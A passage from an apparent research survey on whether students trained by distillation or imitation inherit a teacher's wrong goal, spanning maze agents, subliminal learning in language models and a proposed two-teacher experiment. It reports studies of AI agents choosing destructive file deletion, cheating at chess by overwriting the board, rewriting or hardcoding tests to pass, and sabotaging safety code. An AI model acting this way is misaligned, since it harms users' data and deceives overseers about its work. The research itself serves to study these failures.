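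Student-driven distillation is useful for testing inheritance because it can improve a student's skill without openly showing it the wrong goal. In a maze with the cheese in the corner, for example, turning back from a dead end is right for both a corner-seeker and a cheese-seeker. But this holds only for ideal teachers. Real teachers may recover from unfamiliar positions in ways that depend on their goal, and student-driven distillation collects more of those positions.

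Adding reward to the student's training is riskier. Spigler's own method, which combines student-driven distillation with PPO, brought same-sized students to 103% of the teacher's score on new levels, but those students were no longer learning by imitation alone. Czarnecki and colleagues constructed a small example in which the teacher can tell two states apart and the student can't. When the student is trained on both reward and the teacher's answers, its policy cycles and never settles. They proved that adding a reward for agreeing with the teacher in the next state prevents this cycling.

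### Several students and more varied states

Weltevrede and colleagues concluded, partly from a theorem, that the best results on new levels come from averaging the policies of several students and distilling them on as many different states from the training levels as possible.

The theorem covers games in which new levels are transformed versions of the training levels, such as rotations, and the transformation doesn't change the best action. Let J be the expected total reward, π\* the best policy and $\hat\pi_N$ the average of N students. With a probability chosen in advance,

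$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_N) \le K\left(\kappa\, C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

The constants K, C₁ and C₂ depend on the game, the networks and the data. κ is the farthest a new level can be from the nearest training version, so more varied training makes it smaller. The second term shrinks as the number of students grows, because their individual differences average out.

They tested this with a simulated robot arm that has to move its hand to a target. In training, the arm's shoulder was placed at evenly spaced positions on a circle around the target, and in testing it could be anywhere on the circle. With four training positions, a single student scored 0.78 in testing, an average of 10 students scored 0.86, and an average of 100 students scored 0.98. All of them scored 1.17 in training. Increasing the number of positions helped even more. A single student scored 0.39 with two positions,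 0.78 with four and 1.11 with eight. For plain rotations like these, κ is about 1.41 with two positions, 0.77 with four and 0.39 with eight.

In a variant where the arm's starting pose differed between training levels, adding trajectories from other poses on the same levels raised the test score from 0.39 to 0.48 when the added poses completed the pattern of rotations, and to 0.49 when they were random. Apparently the variety of states mattered more than the exact symmetry that the theorem assumes.

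Weltevrede and colleagues then ran tests in Four Rooms, a grid divided by walls, which doesn't satisfy most of the theorem's assumptions. Their teacher was a PPO agent trained from unusual starting positions, which a separate exploring agent reached by wandering around at the beginning of each episode. The teacher scored 0.92 on training levels and 0.74 on new ones. Students did better on new levels if their data included these unusual starts than if it came only from ordinary play. The average of 10 students distilled on the more varied data generalized significantly better than the teacher, but this required about 12% more steps in the game.

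But wider coverage can harm a behavior cloner. In one dataset, half the states came from the exploring agent, which ignored reward. Distillation worked well on this dataset because the teacher supplied its own probabilities for those states. The cloners had only the recorded moves, so they copied the explorer's moves as well as the teacher's and did considerably worse.

A corner-seeking mouse meets the theorem's requirement for a teacher, which is to be optimal on the training levels, however badly it does elsewhere. But the theorem applies only to changes that leave the best action the same, and moving the cheese away from the corner changes the best route. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that averaging students or covering more positions in corner mazes would correct the goal.

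Averaging across students could also hide differences in the goals they learned. If half of one teacher's students turned toward the corner at a fork and half toward the cheese, the average would show no preference, even though the students had learned two different goals. It is better to examine each student separately when testing for inheritance.

### Shortest paths and trial and error in Habitat

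The students so far learned from reinforcement learners. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (Song, 2025) compares a reinforcement learner directly with an imitator in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. The agent sees the room from its own position and receives the distance and direction to a target. It can move forward 25 centimeters, turn 10 degrees or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimeters of the target.

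Song trained both agents in four indoor scenes, with 2,000 pairs of start and target positions in each. The reinforcement learner used PPO. The imitator had the same architecture as the PPO actor and learned by behavior cloning from the shortest paths that a planner computed for the same pairs. Song then tested both agents on 200 new pairs per training scene and on 994 pairs in 14 new scenes.

The cloner reached the target about 96% of the time on pairs from its training. It did worse on new pairs, where PPO succeeded 96.75% of the time, and PPO also did better in the new scenes. Song then gave the cloner another 2,000 shortest paths per training scene. Its success rate rose to nearly 100% on familiar pairs and its results on new ones improved, but it still reached the target much less often than PPO.

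The gap almost closed on a second measure, success weighted by path length (SPL). A failed attempt scores 0, a successful one scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, and SPL is the average over all attempts. An agent that reaches 90% of targets on paths 25% longer than necessary has an SPL of 0.72, the same as an agent that reaches 72% of targets and always takes the shortest path. The cloner's SPL equaled its success rate, which means it took the shortest path every time it reached the target, while PPO often took a longer one.

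Song suggests that PPO learned to combine pieces of earlier attempts, including failed ones, into routes it had never taken, while the cloner learned what shortest paths have in common. If so, training the cloner on more shortest paths would never close the gap. This is a conjecture, since Song only doubled the number of demonstrations and didn't directly test whether PPO combines pieces of old routes.

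The comparison also changed more than the training method. The cloner imitated a planner, not the PPO agent, so the experiment doesn't show how a student of that agent would have generalized. The planner computed shortest paths using layout information missing from the agent's view, so some of its turns may have seemed arbitrary from that view. During training, the PPO agent went off course, hit walls and recovered, so it encountered far more varied states than the cloner. Its reward also indicated at every step whether it had moved closer to the target along a walkable path. The PPO agent's trajectories would have included detours and recoveries, so a student trained on them might have lost much less performance on unseen levels.

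Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed record of moves and rewards, without letting it play. According to Weltevrede and colleagues, work by Mediratta and colleagues (2024) suggests that behavior cloning generalizes to new levels about as well as the best offline methods. If rewards in a fixed record help so little, PPO's lead in Habitat may come largely from the experience it gathers by exploring, though Habitat's tasks are very different from the ones in that work.

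### Wrong cues that the teacher never used

An imitator can also fail on new levels because it relies on a feature that correlated with the teacher's moves but didn't cause them. Researchers call this causal confusion, a term associated with de Haan and colleagues (2019).

For instance, a maze game might draw the mouse facing the way it last moved. The teacher chooses its moves based on the walls, but in long corridors it usually repeats its last move. If it does so on 85% of steps, a student that always moves the way the mouse is facing will match 85% of the teacher's recorded moves. On its own, that student will walk into the first wall and stay there. It can't have inherited this error, because the teacher doesn't make it. Training on reward would probably correct the error, because an agent stuck at a wall gets no reward, but the loss on the teacher's trajectories hardly penalizes it.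 Letting the student play and training it on the moves the teacher would make at the wall would also help.

Song's agents received their own earlier moves as part of their input, so the cloner could have learned such a cue. Song didn't test whether it did.

Simplicity bias, which led Dominoes students to use the box rather than the photograph, makes students more likely to rely on such cues. But causal confusion can occur even when the wrong cue isn't simpler, as long as it predicts the teacher's recorded moves well.

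Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) show in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* how badly imitators can do in mazes with new walls, though they didn't set out to study causal confusion. They trained imitators on shortest paths through 100 mazes of 5 by 5 squares and tested them on 100 others. Every maze had its start in the lower left corner and its goal in the upper right, so most of the recorded moves were up or right. A cheese-maze student would learn under nearly the same conditions.

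After 1,000 passes through the data, a behavior cloner solved 37% of the training mazes and 2% of the test mazes. After 10,000 passes, it solved every training maze but only 34% of the test mazes. A more capable image network also solved every training maze, and it solved 53% of the test mazes. Gavenski and Rodrigues believe that these networks relied less on spurious features but still hadn't learned to solve mazes in general. They don't identify the features, so the evidence for a particular wrong cue is indirect. With 100 test mazes, the 34% and 53% figures are each uncertain by 9 or 10 percentage points.

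They also tried DAgger, where the student acts and an expert labels the states it reaches. After 1,000 passes, the student solved 57% of the training mazes, compared with 37% for behavior cloning, but only 4% of the test mazes. Visiting more states in the same 100 mazes evidently doesn't replace training on more mazes, at least for students trained this briefly. If a cheese-maze student solved only half of the ordinary new mazes, moving the cheese would mostly test its navigation. Researchers can generate many more cheese mazes than 100, so they may be able to avoid this problem.

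### What a score on new levels leaves open

An agent can score well without responding to its surroundings. Gavenski and Rodrigues recorded a single successful run of MountainCar, a game in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They replayed the same moves from 100 new starting positions, ignoring where the car was, and averaged −104.87, better than the −110 at which the game counts as solved. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward, they looked up the most similar recorded state at each step and repeated the move made there. This scored 3,530, compared with 3,536 for the expert. An experimenter who looked only at these scores could mistake surface copying for an inherited skill, or even an inherited goal.

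Procgen is harder to solve by replaying moves, but in standard CoinRun the coin is at the far right even on new levels. Spigler's teacher and student could both have scored by running right and ignoring the coin, so the student's lower score shows only that it finished fewer levels.

A higher score also doesn't show which goal the student has learned. Suppose a corner-seeking teacher reaches the corner in 80% of ordinary new mazes, where the cheese is in the corner, and its student does so in 90%. The student earns more reward. But if it also reaches the corner in 90% of mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, it has become better at pursuing the wrong goal.

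Reward can mislead about a student's goal even on levels where the two goals require different moves. For example, a clumsy student might lose fewer points than the teacher that followed bad partners from sphere to sphere, but still be trying to follow the partner.

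## Language-model students of biased or cheating teachers

Some of the most relevant evidence on inheritance comes from language models. Several groups have given a model an unwanted tendency, recorded its outputs on tasks that don't elicit that tendency, and trained a second model on those outputs. A corner-seeking mouse recorded only in corner mazes is a similar teacher.

The comparison is limited because most of these language-model teachers got their tendency from an instruction or from supervised training on examples, whereas the mouse got its goal from reward. A tendency can also be much less than a goal, and a student that has only picked up a habit of choosing one action first, or a way of writing plans, can produce some of the same test results as one that has inherited a goal.

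### An agent that deletes too readily

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied language models that act by calling software tools, such as tools for archiving or deleting files. They made a teacher by fine-tuning (further training) a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 150 tasks that all called for a destructive action, such as deleting a file. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and generating reports. The researchers discarded every plan that contained a destructive action and trained a student, a fresh copy of the same Llama model, on the rest. They then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, and recorded whether its first substantive action was destructive.

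The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untuned model. The 35.5% is an average over three training runs with rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, so its standard error is about 15 points. Tiny changes in the training data can change these rates a lot. When an extra check removed one more plan, the least destructive student's rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8%.

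The untuned model is a poor baseline because the student not only imitated a teacher with a deletion bias but also learned to write very short plans that immediately commit to one action. The teacher's plans had about 9 to 14 words and one tool call, while the untuned model wrote about 65 words and made three or four calls. In a test that scores the first action, this change of style can look like a change of preference.

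Dang and colleagues therefore trained students of two other teachers. One, the format-matched teacher, learned from the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. The other learned from random harmless tasks. They also built a second test in which the tools really run and the agent has up to eight turns, so it can look at a file or read a policy before acting.

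| Model | Destructive action first, one turn | Destructive action first, several turns | Episodes ending in destruction, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Students of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Students of the format-matched teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Students of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Even imitating a teacher with no deletion bias raised the rate by 15.2 points in the one-turn test. That increase nearly disappeared when agents could investigate first, but the deleting teacher's students still chose a destructive action first 20.0 points more often than the format-matched students. Dang and colleagues treat this 20.0-point gap as the real effect. It is the better measure because both groups were trained the same way on plans in the same style, and their teachers differed mainly in which tools they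 had learned to choose.

The format-matched control's teacher is biased toward reversible actions, which makes the gap between the control and the deleting teacher's students look larger. On tasks that required deletion, students of a reversible-action teacher took the reversible action in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the untuned model. In the one-turn test, the deleting teacher's students were 28.6 points above the format-matched control but 19.1 points above the random-task control. With several turns, the two controls had nearly the same results on the first action, so the 20-point gap there is more trustworthy.

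The filter is harder to rule out as an explanation. It removed 39% to 84% of the deleting teacher's plans and almost none of the control teachers', so the students trained on different amounts of data and different tasks. The selection of tasks might carry information about the teacher. However, the filter kept most of the plans from larger teachers, with 14 and 32 billion weights, and those teachers' students still became more destructive.

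The result across model families is weaker. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher chose destruction first in 25.5% of trials across three runs (35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%), compared with 16.2% for the untuned Qwen model. This 9.3-point increase is smaller than the increase the random-task teacher caused in Llama students. There was no matching control for Qwen, so learning to write short plans could account for the whole increase.

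Style alone doesn't explain the Llama students' 20-point gap, because the control students had learned the same style. Copying the teacher's visible choices doesn't explain it either, because the deleting teacher's surviving plans used milder actions than the format-matched teacher's. A student that copied them would have become more cautious.

The students' behavior may be best described as a habit of choosing destruction when the instructions leave the choice open. When the instructions forbade destruction, the students destroyed something in at most 3% of trials in nearly every condition, although one reached 14.1%. Dang and colleagues did not test whether their students would work around an obstacle to delete a file, as the corner-seeking mouse goes around walls to reach the corner. Doing so would be better evidence of a goal.

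Students also pick up more ordinary habits from their teachers. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared a programming agent with the teacher whose recorded work it had imitated. The student used all of the teacher's action types, but less evenly than the teacher did. Its successful attempts shared slightly more of the teacher's tool-use patterns than its failed ones did (0.204 against 0.193), but the difference was too small to show that copying the teacher's procedure helped.

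### Subliminal learning

Dang and colleagues set out to extend subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. Researchers instruct a language model to love owls and have it write sequences of numbers. They then train a fresh copy of the model on the numbers, without the instruction, and the copy develops the same preference.

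The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, and a short calculation shows why that helps. Suppose both start from the same weights, and the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Its outputs on some input then change by about $J\Delta_T$, where J lists how fast each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its own weights change by

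$$\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. The calculation doesn't show that the student moves far enough to act differently. It also fails if the student starts from other weights, because the two networks' outputs then no longer differ by $J\Delta_T$. Through this mechanism, a maze student could drift toward the corner-seeker's goal only if it shared the corner-seeker's starting weights.

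Students can sometimes pick up a teacher's preference without starting from the same weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small language models on numbers generated by teachers with a favorite animal. When teacher and student started from the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred that animal more strongly than every control student did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their earlier training data, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

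Traits may pass between different models more easily when the training data carries more meaning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which this transfer occurred when the teacher answered a broad range of questions. However, such answers may contain signs of the trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that follow-up studies found subtle traces of the preference in the text, which human readers could often identify.

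Researchers still disagree about how a student can pick up a teacher's preference from number sequences. Feng and colleagues describe an explanation by Schrodi and colleagues, which traces the effect to rare points in a text where teachers with different biases would continue differently. These points are like forks in a cheese maze, where a single move is strong evidence of the teacher's goal. Tang and colleagues found a cruder signal in how often the teacher used each number. When they replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, 40–92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models, but 5–36% in another family.

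Blank and colleagues explain the effect with a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to a model's internal activations to shift its behavior. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts on the teacher much like such a vector, and that training on the numbers the teacher writes gives the student a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. Students also failed to acquire preferences that no steering vector could produce in the original model. If a student inherits only a constant push, it has something much simpler than a goal that calls for different actions in different places.

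In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found that students can learn part of the condition that triggers a teacher's behavior, along with the behavior itself. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question included a female name, then trained students on number sequences the teacher generated. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with such names and never on the others. Dang and colleagues had run a similar experiment with a teacher that became destructive after a trigger phrase. Its students inherited nothing, but that teacher had learned its rule less thoroughly.

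Dubiński and colleagues also transferred skills from teacher to student. A student trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best single steering vector they could find reached 48.8%. In a harder task, the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random network. Students trained on its soft labels for unrelated text explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, while students trained on its sampled words explained none.

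The chess experiment by Dubiński and colleagues comes closest to goal transfer. The model plays a chess program that it can beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They searched for a steering vector that made the teacher cheat, then trained students on the teacher's number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%. The untuned model tried in 10.9%, and students of teachers without the cheating vector tried in at most 7.3%.

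Winning this way takes several suitable steps, so the students did more than repeat a familiar move. But the untuned model already cheated sometimes, so the students may have inherited a stronger tendency to use an ability they already had. Unlike most of the other teachers, this one got its tendency from a search guided by reward. But the reward was for cheating itself, so the teacher had not learned a wrong goal from a correct reward.

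Subliminal learning also depends heavily on training settings. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favored cats. The students named cats as their favorite animal 3% of the time when training could change all the weights, and 87% of the time when it was restricted to a very small add-on to the network. Tang and colleagues and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) both produced the effect with neither such an add-on nor the kind of training algorithm that Blank and colleagues had concluded was also necessary. A student that fails to inherit a trait under one setup might therefore inherit it under another. Nobody has shown whether these settings matter in the same way for small game-playing networks trained from scratch.

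The transfer doesn't require the teacher to write the training text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers to give harmful responses in one kind of task, such as giving medical advice. In one version, the students wrote their own answers to harmless questions, and the teacher only supplied the probability of each word they had written. The students still became misaligned, and more so than students trained on the teacher's own text. Changing the data while keeping the same teacher changed the amount of misalignment, but the teacher determined which tasks showed it most strongly. This is good evidence that the students learned the pattern from their teacher, although the pattern could be a general habit of giving bad advice rather than a goal. These results also mean that student-driven distillation, which lets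 a maze student choose the states, would not necessarily keep out a teacher's faults.

### A few cheats among the demonstrations

The records can also contain a few bad examples that nobody intended to include. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an arithmetic puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one program file, and a second file tests it. Since the model can edit both files, it can pass by solving the puzzle or rewriting the test.

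Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 attempts from o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and kept those that passed the test. In about 1.2% of these, or some 190 examples, o4-mini had cheated without being prompted to. The researchers then trained smaller models to imitate the kept attempts, and afterwards trained them further with a reward for passing the test.

Right after imitation, the students almost never cheated. During reward training, the student Qwen2.5-7B cheated more and more, reaching over 96% in the final evaluation. The same model did not learn to cheat when it trained on reward without first imitating o4-mini. It also remained honest when the researchers removed the cheating examples before imitation. The few bad examples therefore caused Qwen2.5-7B's later cheating, but Llama3.1-8B imitated the same data and hardly ever cheated.

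In Qwen2.5-7B, imitation seems to have introduced cheating as an option, which reward training then reinforced into a strategy. Reward training can reinforce cheating only if the model sometimes tries it. If a student cheated on 1.2% of attempts, as its training data did, a batch of 32 attempts would include at least one cheat about a third of the time. The cheating is specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization, because the model is rewarded for passing a test that it can rewrite.

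The students may also have copied a particular way of cheating. After imitation and reward training, Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the test. A smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat from reward alone always changed the target number instead. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the difference to the demonstrations, although model size could have contributed.

On ordinary programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in another way, by writing the expected answers to visible tests into its programs. Among its solutions that passed those tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before imitation and reward training to 38% after both. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that models had learned a general disposition to exploit tests. This broader tendency emerged mainly during reward training, since the share for Qwen3-8B was 3% after imitation and 17% after reward training.

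Removing every example of cheating from the training data doesn't always remove the tendency to cheat. In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test. They encouraged it to pass the tests by any means, but kept only its honest solutions. When they then trained the same model on these solutions without the encouragement, it cheated more often than before. Many of the honest solutions came with reasoning about the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. Other models trained on the same solutions also cheated more than they did after ordinary training, so the teacher and student starting as the same model can't explain the whole effect. The students apparently learned the teacher's way of thinking about the problems, even though the data contained only honest solutions.

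A 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues used a teacher more like the mouse, because its faults developed during reward training. As Khalifa and colleagues summarize it, Claude models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated settings, such as by sabotaging safety-related code. Askin and colleagues report that filtering out the cheating episodes did not remove the later misalignment. Misbehavior in such different settings suggests that something broader than a habit of cheating on tests remained after filtering. But the original training had rewarded cheating, and the remaining episodes might have contained the same kind of reasoning as GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions.

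### What a fresh student leaves behind

In other experiments, students copied a teacher's behavior without acquiring its hidden ability. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) studied methods that train a language model to stop using an unwanted ability. A little further training usually restores the ability, so the model must have kept much of what the ability requires.

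Lee and colleagues first showed that this can happen even when a model's behavior looks perfect. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model and a network with random weights to imitate the English-only model, until their outputs nearly matched its outputs on text in both languages. When the researchers trained all three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it quickly, while the student that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only teacher. They got the same result with multiplication and division in place of Korean.

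They then used a teacher that had known Korean before going through one of the unlearning methods. Students that started with random weights copied its poor performance in Korean but did not inherit its hidden ability. They relearned the language much more slowly than the teacher, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen any Korean.

This doesn't contradict the findings on subliminal learning, where students usually start from the same model as their teacher. Lee and colleagues also made students between the two extremes by mixing random noise into the teacher's weights and training the damaged network to imitate the teacher. More noise made the hidden ability harder to recover but also meant the network needed more training.

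A fresh maze student may still learn its teacher's wrong goal, because the corner-seeking teacher acts on that goal in every maze, whereas the unlearned teacher's outputs gave its students little sign of the hidden ability. If a fresh student still prefers the corner on new levels, we need to compare it with students of a cheese-seeking teacher to tell whether the preference came from imitation.

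## A direct test: separating an inherited goal from copied behavior

Comparing students of a corner-seeking teacher with students of a cheese-seeking one would show directly whether imitation passes on a goal. Limited searches up to October 2026 found no experiment that makes this comparison, or that distills any misgeneralizing agent from a game or grid world, although one may exist. The experiment described here is therefore a proposal, and its numbers are invented unless credited to a source.

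### Two teachers with equal skill

Cheese in the Corner suits the test because a short program can work out the best moves in every maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues find the shortest path from the mouse to the cheese with the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which computes the distances between all pairs of points in a network. If the path has d steps, the best possible return is $\gamma^{d-1}$, where γ is the discount factor. The same program can compute the distance to the corner, so an experimenter knows which moves serve each goal. The input shows the complete state of the game, so a student needs no memory.

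The corner-seeking teacher trains at α = 0, with the cheese in the top left corner of every maze. Ordinary training at α = 10%, where about nine mazes in ten still have the cheese in the corner, could produce a teacher with the intended goal. Agents start to seek the cheese reliably at around that value of α, so the experimenter has to test each of these teachers before using it.

Regret-based training can also produce cheese-seekers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that their most flexible method can prevent the wrong goal even at α = 0 if the adversary can move the cheese when it edits a level. If students distilled from the two kinds of cheese-seeker behave alike, the teachers' training method is unlikely to explain the results.

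Each corner-seeker should have a cheese-seeking partner that started from the same random weights. The two should also solve corner mazes equally often and by equally short routes. Otherwise one teacher's students might simply become better at mazes than the other's.

### What the students learn from

Both teachers play the same new corner mazes, and the experimenter keeps only the mazes that both solve. Filtering each teacher's walks separately would give the two groups of students different mazes. A similar filter complicated Dang and colleagues' experiment on deletion. The experimenter then pools the states from both teachers' walks, and each teacher supplies its move probabilities for every state in the pool, so all students see the same states and only the labels depend on the teacher.

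The main comparison uses students with the teachers' architecture and fresh random weights, trained on soft labels from corner mazes alone. Other groups differ from these students in one respect:

| What changes | Versions | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | All four probabilities, or the top move only | Whether the less likely moves carry the goal |
| Demonstrations | Corner mazes only, or some mazes with the cheese elsewhere | How many open examples of the goal a student needs |
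| Starting weights | Fresh, or the weights both teachers started from | Whether a shared start helps the goal pass on |
| Training signal | Imitation, or reward | What a network of this design learns without a teacher |

To check what soft labels add, the experimenter can keep only states where both teachers prefer the same move. Hard-label students of the two teachers then train on identical data, so any difference between them is due to chance. A clearly larger difference between the soft-label students must come from the probabilities. A null result with hard labels alone would prove little, because Dubiński and colleagues found a skill that language-model students learned from soft labels but not from sampled words.

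Soft labels may not require many demonstrations. Tang and colleagues got substantial transfer in fewer training steps with soft labels than with hard ones. A few hundred different texts, each used many times, produced about 90% of the transfer they got from 20,000. But their students were already trained language models. A maze student trained from scratch also has to learn to navigate, which probably takes far more mazes.

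Demonstrations with the cheese away from the corner show the teacher's goal, so they mainly check whether the training works. If the corner-seeker's students don't learn to go past the cheese even from thousands of these demonstrations, their failure to do so without them is no evidence against inheritance. The experimenter could use the same shares of these levels as Abdel Sadek and colleagues, from 0.001% to 10%. This would show whether imitators need fewer of them than agents trained on reward to learn which goal to pursue.

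Shared starting weights may matter less in mazes than in the main experiments on subliminal learning. The calculation that explains their effect assumes that training changes the teacher only slightly, but reinforcement learning from random weights changes it a great deal. Tang and colleagues tested some pairs of Pythia models that had started from the same random weights but were trained on their data in a different order. In these pairs, 47% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and the median gain among them was 6.0 percentage points. With different starting weights and the same order, the figures were 16% and 1.9 points. But in the OLMo family, sharing the training texts helped slightly more than sharing the starting weights.

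To match the language-model experiments more closely, one could first train a single base network to solve mazes, then turn two copies of it into the teachers and use further copies as students. The drawback is that the base network may already have preferences. In Brown and Young's two-stage training, a feature that both objects shared became more valued, while the second object's new feature gained much less value than it otherwise would have. If the base network already valued the corner, students could pick up the corner-seeker's goal more easily than the cheese-seeker's.

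The RL-trained comparison agent learns from reward in the same corner mazes. It will probably go to the corner, as the α = 0 agents did. If students of the cheese-seeking teacher also go there, the preference for the corner doesn't require training on reward. But the comparison agent can't show what the students inherited, because imitation and reward could favor different rules even in the same mazes.

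### The two-teacher control

Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese, and the corner-seeking teacher heads for the corner in 95% of mazes and its students in 80%. This looks like a goal that passed on almost completely. Now suppose that students of the cheese-seeking teacher head for the corner in 70% of the same mazes, although their own teacher does so in only 5%. They can't have inherited that preference. The teacher's influence is the difference between the two groups of students:

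$$\Delta = P(\text{corner} \mid \text{corner-seeking teacher}) - P(\text{corner} \mid \text{cheese-seeking teacher}) = 0.80 - 0.70 = 0.10$$

If the corner-seeker's students go to the corner in 80% of mazes and the cheese-seeker's students do so in 70%, the teacher's influence is 10 percentage points. The other 70 points would appear with either teacher, because they come from the students' shared architecture, training method and training mazes, where every walk ends in the corner. If both groups went to the corner equally often, even in 80% of mazes, the cause would be this shared learning bias rather than inheritance. If the cheese-seeker's students went there in only 10% of mazes, the teacher's influence would be 70 points.

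Tang and colleagues use the same logic. In their soft-label experiments, each control student learns from a placebo teacher, a copy of the same model trained on documents that don't mention animals. They count only the difference between a student and its control as transfer.

A cheese-seeker has a goal of its own to pass on, so it isn't a neutral placebo. The format-matched control in the deletion experiment had a similar flaw, because its teacher favored reversible actions. A planner could serve as a neutral teacher. In each state, it would give equal probability to every move that starts a shortest path to the corner, where the cheese also is. If the planner's students went to the corner in 71% of the test mazes, the corner-seeker would have raised its students' rate by 9 points and the cheese-seeker would have lowered its students' rate by 1. If they went there in 79%, nearly all of the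 10-point difference between the two groups would come from the cheese-seeker, and the inherited goal would be the intended one.

The control fails if the shared bias is too strong. If one group goes to the corner in 99% of mazes and the other in 98%, there is little room for the teacher to have an effect. The experimenter could then weaken the bias by marking the cheese in several grids of the input, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did with the dish, and training new teachers and students on it.

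The rates also depend on how the experimenter counts accidents. A mouse on its way to the corner may run into the cheese, which ends the attempt. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured such accidents in their small mazes by making one of two objects invisible. Their agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the other, so they treat choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it. In Cheese in the Corner, the experimenter can avoid most accidents by choosing mazes where no shortest path to the corner touches the cheese, and can measure the rest by making the cheese invisible.

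### Probes that call for unfamiliar routes

Even a large difference between the groups could come from habits. The corner-seeker's students might have learned to press "up" and "left" more persistently than the cheese-seeker's, which would take them to the corner more often even if they had no goal. To rule this out, the test needs mazes where reaching the corner requires a combination of actions that the demonstrations didn't show.

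The experimenter has to leave something out of the demonstrations. Adding a wall or changing the starting square isn't enough, because both are already random in this game. Leaving out a whole type of move would go too far, because a student that has never seen the mouse step down can't know what the "down" action does, so its failure to step down wouldn't be evidence about its goal. It is safer to show all four moves and leave out long detours.

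Let the mouse start r rows below the corner and c columns to the right of it, and let the shortest path have d steps. The number of steps that lead away from the corner is then

$$k = \frac{d - r - c}{2}$$

because each step down or right needs another step up or left to make up for it. A mouse 6 rows below the corner and 4 columns to the right, with a shortest path of 16 steps, has to step away 3 times. The demonstrations could include only mazes where k is 0 or 1, and the probes could start at k = 4. Three probes seem especially useful:

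- **A blocked route.** The experimenter records a student's walk to the corner, then builds a wall across it so that only a long detour remains.
- **A new start.** The demonstrations leave out every state in which the mouse is in the lower left quarter of the maze, and the student then starts there. The teachers trained on starts in this quarter, so their walks show what a competent corner-seeker or cheese-seeker would do.
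- **A permeable wall.** In CoinRun, the permeable end wall separated two possible goals. In a maze, an inner wall could look normal but let the mouse through. A student that plans its way around walls would never find out, whereas one that keeps pressing "up" and "left" would walk straight through and reach the corner more often than usual. The wall should be only one square thick, because no student has seen the mouse inside a wall.

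In each probe the cheese lies away from the corner. Each also needs a twin with the same walls and start but with the cheese in the corner, to show whether the student can manage the route at all. The three outcomes then predict different results:

| Test | Goal inheritance | Surface copying | The student's own way of generalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese moved, short detours | Each group pursues its own teacher's goal | Students often reach the corner by going up and left | Both groups go to the same place |
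| Usual route blocked | The corner-seeker's students take the detour to the corner | Students get stuck or turn back and forth | Both groups take a detour to the same place |
| New start | Each group pursues its own teacher's goal | Students repeat familiar turns, even into dead ends | Both groups go to the same place |
| Permeable inner wall | The corner rate hardly changes | The corner rate rises | The corner rate hardly changes |
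| Difference between the two groups | Large in every probe | Shrinks as detours get longer | Close to zero in every probe |

Real students will probably show a mixture of habit and an inherited goal. Suppose the groups differ by 30 points in mazes with short detours but by only 5 points in mazes with long ones, and the twin mazes show that both groups can manage the long detours. Most of the 30-point difference would then be due to habit. If the groups instead differed by 28 points in mazes with long detours, that would be good evidence of an inherited goal.

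### Agents and devices

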